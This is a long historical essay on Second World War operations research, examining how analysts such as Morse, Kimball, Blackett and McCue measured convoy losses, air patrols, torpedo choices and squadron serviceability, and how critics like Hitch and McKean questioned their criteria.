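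A geometrical argument also favours large convoys, but its result differs slightly from the statistical one. According to Lloyd and colleagues, a U-boat had to get through the ring of escorts, and once inside it sank about the same number of ships however large the convoy was. Its chance of getting through depended on how closely the escorts were spaced. If four convoys merge, the combined convoy has four times the area but only twice the perimeter, so four times as many escorts stand twice as close together. With the same total number of U-boats attacking, each merchant ship is twice as safe. The statistical formula makes each ship four times as safe, because it divides losses by the number of escorts and leaves out the length of the ring.

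If a convoy grows but its escort doesn't, the geometrical argument implies that the ring of escorts becomes thinner, so losses per attack should rise with the square root of the number of ships. Over the threefold range of convoy sizes in the wartime data, losses per attack would rise by a factor of about 1.7. Rough data could easily hide a change of that size, so Morse and Kimball's finding that losses "did not depend" on convoy size doesn't rule it out.

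Larger convoys can be the better choice even if the formula is wrong, although by less than the wartime analysts thought. If a convoy of 20 loses five ships and a convoy of 60 with the same escort loses 8.7, for example, the share lost still falls from 25 to 14 per cent.

### U-boats that stayed outside the ring

Both arguments depend on the assumption that U-boats slip inside a convoy and fire at individual ships from close range, as the most successful commanders, the "aces", did. In September 1940 the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Division considered an alternative that it called "browning", in which a U-boat would stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire a salvo at the convoy as a whole. For a convoy of 45 ships, the division calculated that between 70 and 95 per cent of torpedoes fired from just ahead of the beam would hit a ship.

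When U-boats use this tactic, a torpedo is twice as likely to hit a ship in a convoy four times as large, because the convoy is twice as deep and its ships fill twice as much of the horizon. The ring of escorts gives no protection, because the U-boats don't have to cross it. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that merging four convoys would double the danger to each ship from this tactic but halve the danger from aces.

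They tested the idea with a computer simulation of SC 107, using the actual positions of its ships and random errors based on post-war measurements of German torpedoes:

| | Actual attacks, over four days | Simulated salvo, within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32 | 64 |
| Ships sunk | 15 | 29 |
| Ships sunk per U-boat present | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Ships sunk per torpedo | 0.47 | 0.45 |

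A German analyst who counted ships per torpedo would have seen no reason to change tactics, but counting ships per U-boat would have shown a gain of about 70 per cent. Ships per U-boat was probably the better measure, because Germany made about 70,000 torpedoes and fired only about 10,000. The aces' ideal of "one torpedo, one ship" therefore saved torpedoes when they were not scarce. Lloyd and colleagues examined 17 patrols by ten U-boats between November 1942 and June 1943 and found that the crews fired only 12 per cent of the torpedoes they carried. Another 47 per cent remained unfired aboard U-boats in packs that attacked convoys.

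The simulation doesn't overturn the case for large convoys. Merging four convoys into one would still give the U-boats fewer convoys to find. If they found the merged convoy a quarter as often as they had found the four combined, and attacked with packs of the same size, total losses would halve even if hits per torpedo doubled. Salvo attacks make merging harmful only if the Germans can bring many more U-boats to each battle. Hits per torpedo also can't double if each torpedo already has a 70 per cent chance of hitting.

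The Germans never adopted the tactic, so no battle can confirm the result. The model also assumes that two flotillas of eight U-boats could form up on either side of the convoy and fire before the escorts reacted. This is plausible for SC 107 but less so once escorts had good radar. Lloyd and colleagues advise against a precise estimate and suggest that sinkings might have risen by tens of per cent. Even so, the wartime relation between convoy size and losses described how U-boats attacked in 1941 and 1942, and a change in German tactics could have made it outdated.

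### Hitch's objection

Even a correct exchange rate could have been the wrong number to maximise. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, raised the general problem after the war. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) argued that operations research is only as valid as its criteria, and that its literature had neglected how to choose them. In his view, analysts usually took the first plausible measure that came to mind, or, if they thought of several, tried them all and compromised between the results or let a commander do so.

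This comes close to what Morse and Kimball had advised, but Hitch thought the matter too important to treat so casually. He argued that using the wrong criterion meant answering the wrong question, and warned that without better ways of choosing criteria, operations research methods might prove "worse than useless" in their new uses in government and industry.

His RAND colleague McKean (1953) elaborated the argument in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*. Sub-optimisation means that someone below the highest level of an organisation chooses from a fairly narrow list of options. It is unavoidable, since no government or firm can make every decision at the top. But a department can improve by its own measure while the whole organisation does worse. For example, a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense may reduce the firm's profits by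 giving up sales that would have been worth the extra cost.

McKean especially distrusted ratios because they ignore the scale of an operation, and he thought the right general criterion was gains minus costs. Suppose the Allies sink 10 U-boats and lose 100 merchant ships, an exchange rate of 0.1. They could double it by sinking 20 U-boats for the same 100 ships, or by sinking 10 and losing only 50 ships. The exchange rate is 0.2 in both cases, but someone responsible for Britain's food supply would probably prefer the second, at least in the short run. Because the exchange rate depends on the square of *c*, an admiral could also achieve a very high one by giving all his escorts to one convoy and leaving the other ships in harbour, but those ships would deliver nothing.

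The percentage of ships lost is a better guide, but it also leaves out time. Large convoys are slower because ships have to keep station, and they crowd the ports when they arrive, as Naval Gazing points out. Some of the resulting expense falls on docks and railways, outside the Navy's accounts. McKean warned about overlooking the costs that one department's choice imposes on another.

Suppose 100 ships make a round trip every 60 days in small convoys and lose 4 per cent of their number each time. In large convoys they lose only 2 per cent, but the trip takes 72 days. If every surviving ship delivers one cargo per trip and nobody replaces the lost ships, they deliver:

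| | Small convoys | Large convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Cargoes in year 1 | 521 | 471 |
| Cargoes in year 2 | 408 | 426 |
| Cargoes in year 3 | 319 | 385 |
| Total | 1,249 | 1,281 |
| Ships left after three years | 48 | 74 |

Large convoys halve the percentage lost per trip, but they deliver about 10 per cent less cargo in the first year, and their cumulative deliveries move ahead only during the third. Which convoy size is better depends on how urgently Britain needs the cargo and how quickly shipyards can replace the losses. McKean describes the same difficulty for a firm choosing between profits now and profits later. It can't "maximise profits" until its managers decide how much they care about each period.

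### The case for the wartime analysts

Morse and Kimball went too far when they wrote that the case for large convoys was persuasive "from any point of view", since their calculation included neither delay nor congestion. The recommendation is easier to defend, because doubling the escorts was predicted to change the exchange rate by a factor of four, and a delay of 10 or 20 per cent would have been small by comparison. The commander, who made the decision, could still weigh any delay in the ports against the ships saved.

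The two sides disagree most clearly about who should choose the measure. McKean thought the customer could describe his general objectives, but the researcher should usually select the criterion. Morse and Kimball wanted the official to help. For convoys, the official's help had an advantage, because the value of a cargo in a given month depended on food stocks and plans for future operations, which an analyst of U-boat attacks might know little about. Hitch identified a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the commander can't choose a measure, such as deliveries per month, if nobody lists it as an option.

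McKean's standard is also hard to meet. He wanted the lower level to use the criterion that top-level executives would adopt if they examined the question themselves, but he conceded that all operations research leaves out some alternatives and relies on imperfect criteria. Subtracting losses from gains requires somebody to value merchant ships, U-boats, cargo and time in a common unit. The exchange rate avoids that step, so it is easier to calculate during a campaign but less complete.

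McCue judges the wartime analysts more favourably than Hitch did. He argues that their measures did not assume the answer in advance, and that later military studies have rarely chosen measures as well. The convoy figures support him because they were counts from the records rather than scores that depended on the analyst's judgement. If large convoys had lost ships in proportion to their size, the same records would have shown it, and the analysts would have had no case for enlarging convoys.

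Not all wartime analysts rejected the criticism. Bernard Koopman, who developed much of the mathematics of search in the US Navy's group, later gave an address on the fallacies of operations research. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch agreed with him that the most common fallacies arose in choosing figures of merit and measures of effort, the numerators and denominators of the ratios the wartime groups had used.

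## Comparing unlike weapons and missions in one unit

Choosing between operations was harder than working out the exchange rate of a single operation, because each might help the war in a different way. In late 1942, the RAF could use a long-range aircraft to escort convoys, to bomb the French ports where U-boats refitted, or to search the Bay of Biscay. Escorts saved merchant ships, bombing delayed repairs, and patrols over the Bay occasionally sank a U-boat. Analysts had to convert these results into one unit before they could say which use was best.

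Morse and Kimball warned that a unit could prejudge the question by leaving out something important, and that it was sometimes almost impossible to find a practicable unit that avoided this. They advised analysts to count only physical results and to list what this left out. They also wanted a large margin before one alternative was judged better, so analysts were to treat two that differed by less than a hemibel as equally effective.

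### Ships saved per hundred sorties

For the late-1942 problem, the measure for each mission was the number of merchant ships it saved per hundred sorties. Escort flying could be measured in this unit directly. U-boats attacked or threatened convoys from Britain about a tenth of the time. Morse and Kimball compared losses in threatened convoys with and without air escort, and calculated that 100 sorties to threatened convoys saved about 30 ships. If aircraft had to escort every convoy all the time, only one sortie in ten would go to a convoy in danger, so 100 sorties would save about three ships.

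Bombing the bases sank no U-boats, but photographs taken after the raids suggested that the damage had deprived the Germans of about 15 U-boat months, the equivalent of keeping 15 U-boats in port for a month. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved 15 × 0.8 = 12 ships. The raids took about 1,100 sorties, so they saved roughly one ship per hundred sorties.

Every hundred sorties over the Bay of Biscay sank about half a U-boat and delayed others by a total of about one U-boat month. A U-boat lasted about ten months on patrol and sank about 0.8 ships a month, so sinking one saved about eight ships. A hundred sorties therefore saved nearly five ships, about four by sinking U-boats and the rest by delaying them.

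Morse and Kimball used a second method to check the estimate of eight ships saved. In 1942 Germany was building enough U-boats but was short of crews, who took six months to train. Morse and Kimball therefore counted each sunk U-boat as six U-boat months lost, or about six ships saved. On this basis, sinking half a U-boat saved three ships and the delay saved one more, so they put the value of the Bay patrols at between four and five ships saved.

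The two routes agree less closely than they seem to. At 0.8 ships a month, six U-boat months are worth 4.8 ships rather than six, and the Bay patrols would then save only 3.2 ships per hundred sorties, about the same as routine escort. The second route also makes the doubtful assumption that the training schools could produce an extra crew to replace a lost one. If the schools were already working at full capacity, they couldn't, and Germany would be one U-boat short for as long as the lost one would have survived, which favours the first route.

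McCue found a larger uncertainty in the figure of 0.8. Sternhell and Thorndike give 1.6 ships for each month a U-boat spent at sea in the same period, exactly twice as many. U-boats spent about half their time in port, so he suspects that Morse and Kimball used an average that included it. Post-war data point to about one ship per month at sea. Keeping the ten-month life, the three figures give these results:

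| Ships saved per 100 sorties | At 0.8 ships per U-boat month | At 1.0 | At 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorting threatened convoys | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4.8 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Escorting all convoys | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The missions rank in the same order in every column, but part of that ranking is unreliable under Morse and Kimball's rule. The Bay patrols beat routine escort by a full hemibel only at 1.6 ships a month. At the other two values, an analyst should have treated the two missions as equivalent. Escorting threatened convoys is clearly the best use in the first two columns and leads by just under a hemibel in the third.

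The share of escort sorties that reached threatened convoys mattered more than these corrections. If that share is *f*, 100 sorties save 30*f* ships. Routine escort has an *f* of 0.1, so 100 sorties save three ships. If intelligence raised *f* to one in six, they would save five, which matches Morse and Kimball's upper figure for the Bay.

The sorties in the denominator were also not equivalent. Morse and Kimball pointed out that commanders could occasionally divert bombers from other work to raid the U-boat bases but could not use the same bombers to escort convoys. A sortie against a base therefore did not always take an aircraft away from the convoys. But McCue notes that neither wartime analysis counted aircraft losses, which were surely heavier over defended ports than over the sea. Bombing the bases would have looked even worse if measured by ships saved per aircraft lost.

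Morse and Kimball suggested sending aircraft to threatened convoys if very few aircraft were available, and putting part of a larger force over the Bay, but they did not claim that the figures settled the matter. The arithmetic had less influence on actual decisions. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine service, Blackett's statistics and some experimental raids showed that bombing the U-boat pens was almost useless, but his analysis did not overcome disputes within and between the services. The British reached roughly the right allocation only because the United States insisted on how they used American-built bombers.

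### What one Liberator could do

One of these bombers was the Liberator, a four-engined aircraft that could reach the middle of the Atlantic, where convoys had otherwise sailed without air cover. Blackett chose the individual Liberator as his denominator and asked how many ships it would save before it was lost or worn out. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, sets out the calculation from a paper that went to the Cabinet's Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee in February 1943:

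| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost per day without air cover | 75 ÷ 43 | 1.74 |
| Ships lost per day with air cover | 24 ÷ 38 | 0.63 |
| Ships saved per day of cover | 1.74 − 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Sorties per day of cover | 147 ÷ 38 | 3.9 |
| Sorties per ship saved | 3.9 ÷ 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Ships saved in a life of 45 sorties | 45 ÷ 3.5 | 13 |
| U-boats sunk in 45 sorties | 45 × 43/147 × 0.08 | 1 |
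| Ships saved by sinking one U-boat | Blackett's estimate | 3 |
| Total ships saved | 13 + 3 | 16 |

In the calculation of U-boats sunk, 43 is the number of attacks crews made during the 147 sorties, and 0.08 is the share of attacks that sank a U-boat.

One ship saved for every 3.5 sorties is about 29 per hundred, close to Morse and Kimball's 30 for threatened convoys. The two figures may draw on some of the same battles, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that Blackett's days of air cover were mostly days when U-boats were close by. A Liberator that escorted convoys whether or not they were threatened would directly save about a tenth as many ships, or 1.3 in its lifetime instead of 13.

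Blackett valued a sunk U-boat at three ships, while Morse and Kimball valued it at six or eight. The choice makes little difference for the Liberator, because using eight would only raise its total from 16 ships to 21. It matters much more for the Bay patrols, whose main result was sinking U-boats. At three ships per U-boat, the half a U-boat sunk per hundred sorties would count as 1.5 ships, and the patrols would save about 2.3 ships in total, fewer than routine escort.

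The comparison of covered and uncovered days also has weaknesses. U-boats gathered in the part of the Atlantic that aircraft did not reach, so convoys without cover probably met more of them, which would explain some of the difference in losses. Ships also sank in batches, so chance affects the totals more than it would if each ship were lost independently. If each successful attack sank five ships, the records contain about 15 such attacks on uncovered days and 5 on covered ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to air cover about 4 per cent of the time.

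A Liberator could expect to complete only about 20 sorties over Germany. MacKay argues that saving 16 ships was certainly worth more than the damage the aircraft would do there, but he acknowledges that Blackett's paper does not include this comparison. MacKay's own comparison gives bombing an advantage by allowing the aircraft 45 sorties over Germany, more than twice the number it could expect to complete.

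An analyst would have to express bomb damage and lost ships in the same unit to complete the calculation. Morse and Kimball considered money, but thought the price of a building or ship could differ greatly from its value to a country at war. They preferred to count the man-months needed to replace the munitions and ships and rebuild the factories. They warned that such a study was usually futile unless the analyst worked at a high level of command, because no single service held all the records.

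Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, replied that there were so many U-boats that the proposed transfer of aircraft would prevent a negligible share of their successes. MacKay calls this assertion without a denominator, and Harris indeed offered no figure to test. At 16 ships saved per aircraft, two squadrons of 16 Liberators each would save 512 ships, about half of Allied losses in the North Atlantic in 1942. But a version of Harris's doubt deserves an answer, because the number of ships saved by the first aircraft can't simply be multiplied by the size of the force.

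### Cruiser-months and torpedo protection

The number of ships saved is a poor measure when most of the ships hit don't sink. The Admiralty's Director of Naval Operations Research wanted to know which threats new British cruisers most needed protection from, so he counted the months each damaged cruiser spent under repair and counted a sunk cruiser as 36 months, roughly the time needed to build another. Morse and Kimball thought dockyard time was a good measure because more money or trained men could not put a ship back in service before the yard had finished.

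Torpedoes did more total harm to cruisers than bombs did, although a simple count of casualties would have ranked bombs first. Bombs caused more than half of all cruiser casualties, but a torpedo casualty meant the loss of about three times as many cruiser-months as a bomb casualty. Most of the cruisers that bombs sank had suffered underwater damage from near misses. Morse and Kimball concluded that designers should improve underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline, and that crews needed better equipment and training for fighting fires.

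The value of 36 months for a sunk cruiser is a judgement, but the conclusion probably doesn't depend on it. Suppose bombs sink 10 per cent of the cruisers they hit and put the rest in dock for 4 months, while torpedoes sink 40 per cent and put the rest in dock for 12. The average loss per hit is then 7.2 cruiser-months for bombs and 21.6 for torpedoes, a ratio of three. Halving the value to 18 months lowers the ratio to 2.7, and doubling it to 72 raises it only to 3.3.

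The advice to give up armour is harder to justify from these figures. They show how much damage bombs did to cruisers that had the armour, and the armour may be one reason the damage per hit was low. To estimate how much more damage bombs would do without it, analysts needed to compare similar hits on ships with thicker and thinner decks.

Anti-torpedo nets, which merchant ships hung from booms along their sides, raised the question of cost. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of German electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-propelled kind, and U-boats carried the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. The nets stopped 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent of the torpedoes that struck them. Because they covered only three-quarters of the ship, the overall protection was 44 per cent.

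The case for nets weakened when analysts looked at what they had achieved. About 590 ships had been fitted with nets, and U-boats had torpedoed 25 of these, ten of which had their nets out. Morse and Kimball expected 7.5 of the ten to sink without nets, and estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of about 3.5 ships and their cargoes. Fitting all 590 ships had cost about twice the value of what was saved, not counting maintenance, extra fuel and time lost through slower sailing. The analysts recommended fitting no more.

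The nets had worked as well as their designers could have hoped, since 44 per cent of 7.5 is 3.3. But U-boats hit only about 4 per cent of the ships that carried nets, and 12 of the 25 ships did not have them out. If those 12 had used their nets with equal success, about four more ships would have been saved, bringing the total to 7.7 and covering the initial cost of about seven ships. The evaluation therefore measured how crews used the nets as well as how well the equipment worked. It supported ending the programme but not scrapping the nets already fitted. The money for those nets was already spent, so the decision to keep using them depended only on running costs and the ships they might still save.

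### Steam and electric torpedoes

The US Navy's evaluation of its own torpedoes avoided most problems of conversion. Its steam torpedoes, the Mark 14 and Mark 23, ran at 46 knots but left a visible wake. The electric Mark 18 was slower, at 29 knots, but left no wake, so its supporters expected that targets would have no warning and escorts would have no track to follow back to the submarine.

Analysts compared attacks by submarines under a single command over four months. Crews tended to fire the electric torpedo from closer range, so the analysts excluded all attacks from more than 4,000 yards. They then divided the success rates of the two kinds of torpedo by type of target:

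| Target | Better torpedo | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | Steam | 1.14 |
| Destroyers | Steam | 1.4 |
| Escort and patrol vessels | Steam | 2.5 |
| Large warships | Electric | About 1.2 |

The analysts estimated that submarines carrying only electric torpedoes in 1944 would have sunk about 100 fewer merchant ships than submarines carrying only steam ones. They thought electric torpedoes would probably not have saved any American submarines, because the escorts of merchant convoys counterattacked as often and as accurately whichever kind a submarine fired. They recommended steam torpedoes for merchant ships and electric ones for large warships.

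If the less effective torpedo had been safer, the Navy would have had to decide how many Japanese merchant ships an American submarine was worth. But the estimated saving in submarines was zero, so the steam torpedo was better whatever value the Navy put on a submarine. This conclusion depends on the counterattack records, and submarine losses were too rare for four months of attacks to show a small difference in risk.

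The result also shows when the hemibel rule is too strict. A ratio of 1.14 is about a ninth of a hemibel, but it means a difference of 100 ships in a campaign that sinks about 800. The submarines already had both kinds of torpedo available, so even a small gain was worth having if real. Morse and Kimball's rule suits comparisons of very different operations, where the conversions alone may be wrong by a factor of two. Here both torpedoes did the same job, so no conversion was needed.

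Morse and Kimball's comparison of submarines and aircraft for sinking ships is a better case for the rule. A submarine spent about ten days a month in its patrol area and searched 6,000 square miles a day. With one merchant ship per thousand square miles, it would sight 60 ships a month and sink one in eight, or 7.5. A long-range aircraft spent perhaps 40 hours a month over the shipping area and searched 500 square miles an hour, so it would sight 20 ships and sink one in 40, or half a ship. The submarine was better by a factor of 15, which is more than two hemibels, and this ratio doesn't depend on the assumed density of shipping, which affects both equally. One submarine was worth about a squadron of aircraft, although Morse and Kimball noted that the comparison left out the cost and losses of each and the other work aircraft could do.

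### The next sortie is not an average sortie

All these figures are averages over past work, but a commander deciding where to send one more aircraft needs to know what that aircraft will add. In Blackett's figures, for example, the first 3.9 sorties a day cut losses from 1.74 ships to 0.63, a saving of 29 ships per hundred sorties. Another 3.9 sorties a day over the same convoys could save at most the remaining 0.63 ships, or 16 per hundred sorties. If the second group cut losses by the same proportion as the first, it would save about ten per hundred.

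This is the sound part of Harris's objection. MacKay answers that Blackett's calculation holds as long as additional aircraft patrol areas that would otherwise have no air cover, and in February 1943 there was still a large gap in the middle of the Atlantic. The average was therefore a fair guide for the first few squadrons. It could not have held for a hundred Liberators, because at 16 ships each they would have had to save 1,600 ships, and the Allies lost only about a thousand in the North Atlantic in all of 1942.

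Threatened convoys could also use only a limited number of escort sorties. Suppose a commander has 1,000 sorties a month, and threatened convoys can use 200 of them, saving 30 ships per hundred sorties. He saves 60 ships there and another 36 by sending the other 800 sorties to the Bay, where they save 4.5 per hundred. If he sent all 1,000 to escort convoys because that mission had the best average, he would still save about 60 ships, because the extra aircraft would find no convoys in danger.

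The Germans could also change these values. The Bay patrols' rate of half a U-boat sunk per hundred sorties covers the last six months of 1942, when German crews were returning to safer habits. Sightings fell from 11.6 per thousand flying hours in August to 4.1 in November. If a sortie lasted ten hours and the same share of sightings ended in a sinking, the ships saved by sinkings fell from about eight per hundred sorties to three. Using the half-year average to plan December's flying would therefore have overestimated the number of ships saved.

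The value of sinking a U-boat was also falling. McCue calculates that convoy escorts and their supporting aircraft sank about 0.2 U-boats for every convoyed merchant ship lost in January 1942, and about 0.8 in January 1944. If the number of ships a U-boat sank in its lifetime fell in the same proportion, destroying one saved eight ships at the start of this period and two at the end.

Effort can also be counted in man-hours, which avoids valuing U-boats in ships. Each hour flown over the Bay took about 33 man-hours, including maintenance, so the 104,080 hours flown in 1942 and 1943 took about 3.4 million. McCue divides this by the 44 U-boats that the patrols sank, which gives 78,000 man-hours per U-boat. The Germans needed between 250,000 and 800,000 man-hours to build one. McCue leaves out the work of building the aircraft on the grounds that few crashed while searching.

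Measured in man-hours, Germany lost at least three times as much labour to the patrols as Britain put into them. But an operation with a favourable ratio can still be the wrong use of an aircraft if another mission would achieve more. Man-hours also don't measure how well the campaign served its purpose, as McCue recognises when he returns to the subject of merchant ships.

### When missions affect each other

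Scoring each mission separately assumes that its value doesn't depend on the others. This was false in the U-boat war, because the missions targeted the same U-boats. If aircraft sank a U-boat in the Bay of Biscay, convoy escorts could not meet it later. Sinking a U-boat in the Bay was also worth less if escorts would soon have sunk it anyway.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Germany sends out 10 new U-boats a month and each sinks 0.8 ships a month. Accidents and other causes destroy 5 per cent of the U-boats at sea each month. Convoy escorts destroy another 5 per cent, and so do Bay patrols. The number at sea settles where monthly losses equal the 10 new arrivals:

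| Allied effort | Share of U-boats lost per month | U-boats at sea | Merchant ships sunk per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 200 | 160 |
| Escorts only | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Bay patrols only | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 15% | 67 | 53 |

Each effort alone saves 80 ships a month. Adding the two scores would credit them with saving all 160 ships, although together they save 107. If the Allies were running both efforts and stopped one, they would lose only 27 more ships a month. Both 80 and 27 are correct values for a single effort, the first when the other is absent and the second when the other is already running.

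During the war, Morse and Kimball built a model of how U-boats circulated between port and sea, but the analysts never combined their studies of searching, attacking and escorting into a single account of the campaign. McCue later did this with a more detailed circulation model, which follows new U-boats from Germany into the Atlantic, through their attacks on convoys and back across the Bay of Biscay to repair yards in France. Because sinkings and delays in one place change the number of U-boats elsewhere, the model can estimate the merchant ships lost under a whole plan instead of adding up separate scores for its parts.

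He used it to examine what might have happened without convoy escorts, with more or fewer tanker submarines to refuel U-boats at sea, and with twice the repair capacity. Repair capacity affects how much the Allies gain by delaying a U-boat's return. If the yards have a queue, a U-boat that arrives home a week late may wait a week less for repairs, in which case the Allies gain nothing. If the yards have space, the U-boat spends a week less on patrol. Morse and Kimball's conversion counts the full delay as a gain in both cases.

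McCue ran the case without Bay patrols twice, once with U-boats crossing on the surface and once with them submerging anyway. A surfaced crossing of the patrolled area was about three and a half days shorter than a mostly submerged one, so each U-boat would gain about a week per round trip if it surfaced again once the patrols stopped. If their captains stayed cautious, the Germans would lose that week without any Allied flying. An analyst cannot tell which of these would happen from averages over the months of patrolling.

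After the war, analysts faced the same problem in air defence, where they commonly ranked weapons by cost per kill. *Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) examines this practice using a simplified mathematical model of an attack on a defended target. It finds the measure suitable in many situations if the parts of a defence don't affect each other. When they do, the paper's analysis indicates that cost per kill often misleads unless it takes the whole defence into account.

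Suppose 100 bombers attack a city. Fighters that cost 60 units shoot down half of them, and guns that cost 20 units shoot down a fifth of those that get past. With both in place, the fighters destroy 50 bombers at 1.2 units each and the guns destroy 10 at 2 units each, so the guns look like the worse investment. Without the fighters, the guns would face all 100 bombers and destroy 20 at 1 unit each, less than the fighters' 1.2. The guns' cost per bomber doubles when the fighters are present only because the fighters leave them fewer targets.

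The score can also be wrong in the other direction. If gunfire had been scattering the bombers and making them easier for fighters to shoot down, removing the guns would raise the fighters' cost per kill. It is safer to compare complete defences of equal cost. In the example, fighters and guns together cost 80 units and stop 60 bombers, so spending all 80 units on fighters is better only if the fighters alone stop more than 60.

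## Serviceability, tonnage and acreage: figures that misled commanders

Commanders also used their own figures to run their forces from month to month. The RAF counted aircraft fit to fly, the German U-boat command counted tons of merchant shipping sunk, and RAF Bomber Command counted tons of bombs dropped and acres of city destroyed. An analyst might calculate an exchange rate once to settle an argument, but these totals came in regularly, and officers knew their superiors would judge them by the results.

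Such a figure can mislead because it is a poor proxy, because people miscount it or because they game it. Even an accurate count of a poor proxy has little to do with the result wanted. Miscounting is an honest mistake, as when gunners claimed aircraft that had flown home. Gaming means deliberately raising the number in ways that don't help the war. All three can produce good figures alongside poor results, but they need different remedies. Stricter checking of claims won't improve a poor proxy, and punishing people for lying won't help if they were honestly mistaken.

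### Aircraft that were fit to fly

Serviceability is the share of a unit's aircraft that are fit to fly at a given time. Coastal Command expected its squadrons to keep this figure high. A higher figure meant more aircraft were available to search for U-boats, but a squadron could meet the target without flying them.

Suppose a squadron has 12 aircraft and a target of 75 per cent, so nine must be fit to fly at any time. Each sortie lasts ten hours, and afterwards the aircraft spends two days with the ground crews, who can work on six aircraft at once. In a 30-day month of good weather, the squadron's figures depend on how often it flies:

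| Sorties per day | Aircraft under repair | Serviceability | Flying hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 83% | 300 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 75% | 450 |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 600 |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 900 |

A squadron that never flies has 100 per cent serviceability, and one that just meets its serviceability target flies half as much as it could. Trying to fly more than three sorties a day would not increase flying, because three already keep the ground crews fully occupied. Aircraft would queue for repair, and serviceability would drop below 50 per cent.

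Coastal Command's research section reached a more general version of this conclusion in a report of November 1942. Williams, who had studied the depth-charge settings, began the work, and the biologist Cecil Gordon supervised it. According to the Air Ministry, they found that a squadron needed the right level of serviceability, not necessarily a high one, to achieve its maximum effort. They counted the hours each aircraft spent flying and under maintenance, the days it spent waiting for spare parts or tools, and the days it was fit to fly but did not, which counted as successes in the serviceability figure.

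The report also criticised the RAF for assigning ground staff according to the number of aircraft. Technical work grows in proportion to flying, so a squadron that flies 1,752 hours a month needs about twice as much of it as one that flies 876. Yet two squadrons of 20 aircraft each would receive the same number of men even if one flew twice as much. Gordon's section wanted commanders to decide on the flying first and then plan the maintenance to fit it.

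### The trial with 502 Squadron

The section tested planned flying on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers on anti-submarine patrols. It drew up the squadron's flying plan and sent aircraft out whenever the weather was fit. It then added one sortie per fit day until one aircraft was always waiting for men to work on it, which showed that the ground crews as a whole had no idle time. An observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour, and the section also tracked the men, in case a shortage in one trade was holding up the rest. In the 12-aircraft example, flying enough to keep one aircraft always waiting would leave five fit to fly, or 42 per cent, far below the target.

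In three months of the five-month trial, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its previous maximum and 79 per cent more than the best average of any squadron over a single period. The Air Ministry attributes most of this to the planning of the flying, since the section changed little in the maintenance organisation beyond keeping it fully employed. With a gain of 61 per cent, a squadron of 20 aircraft would fly as much as 32 aircraft did at the previous rate.

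The evidence comes from only one squadron, and in two of the five months the gain was smaller or absent. The men may also have worked faster because an observer was recording their work every half-hour. But this effect would have had to be very large to account for the whole gain, and the section had a simpler explanation, that the men had previously not had enough aircraft to repair.

Planned flying also changed how Coastal Command thought about weather. The command was losing about a quarter of the sorties it wanted to fly, mostly because of bad weather. The researchers realised that over a long period these losses need not reduce the total number of sorties, because the ground crews' maintenance capacity set the limit. If fog cancelled Monday's sorties, the squadron could fly more on Tuesday with the aircraft it had not used.

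### When high serviceability was useful

This argument applies to routine patrols, for which one day is much like another. The Officers Advanced Training School's *Officers advanced school* (1945), an RAF course paper on planned flying, distinguishes these patrols from the work of fighter and bomber squadrons, whose opportunities were "fleeting". A fighter squadron that has half its aircraft dismantled when a raid arrives can't make up the loss the next day. The Air Ministry makes the same point about convoy battles that lasted only a few days. For such units, the number of aircraft ready at the critical moment is close to the result a commander wants, so he may reasonably keep some idle to have them ready.

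Low serviceability could also be a sign of real trouble. According to *Bomber Harris*, an account of Bomber Command under Arthur Harris, squadrons flying the Stirling heavy bomber seldom reached 50 per cent serviceability. In December 1942 Harris complained that the aircraft had made no worthwhile contribution for some time.

Two Liberator squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 aircraft in July 1943. Ignizio writes in *The Waddington Effect*, a modern retelling, that only about 20 were ready at any given time, and treats the other half as wasted. They may have been, if they were waiting for spare parts, but the best-run squadron in the 12-aircraft example would also report 50 per cent. An inspector would need to know how much the Liberators were flying to tell whether the squadrons were wasting aircraft or using them well.

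To fly more, a squadron that had been flying too little would have had to let its readiness rate fall. Walton, a historian of Coastal Command's research section, lists improved readiness rates among the section's main contributions, which can give the wrong impression of what planned flying did.

### Flying hours per man and per aircraft

By 1945 the RAF was teaching its officers to measure efficiency by the flying hours a unit achieved per servicing man and per aircraft. A unit that stays on the ground scores zero on both. The two ratios also work as a check on each other, because a commander can improve one by using more of the other resource:

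| | Squadron A | Squadron B |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12 | 12 |
| Servicing men | 150 | 300 |
| Flying hours per month | 900 | 1,200 |
| Hours per aircraft | 75 | 100 |
| Hours per man | 6 | 4 |

Squadron B gets more hours from each aircraft, but Squadron A gets more from each man. B's additional 150 men add only 300 hours, or two hours each, so they would probably be more useful elsewhere. The course paper likewise concludes that a unit with high hours per aircraft and low hours per man has too many men. Which ratio matters more depends on whether aircraft or men are scarcer. Coastal Command was short of suitable aircraft in 1942, whereas in early 1944 the Air Ministry was worried about a critical shortage of manpower.

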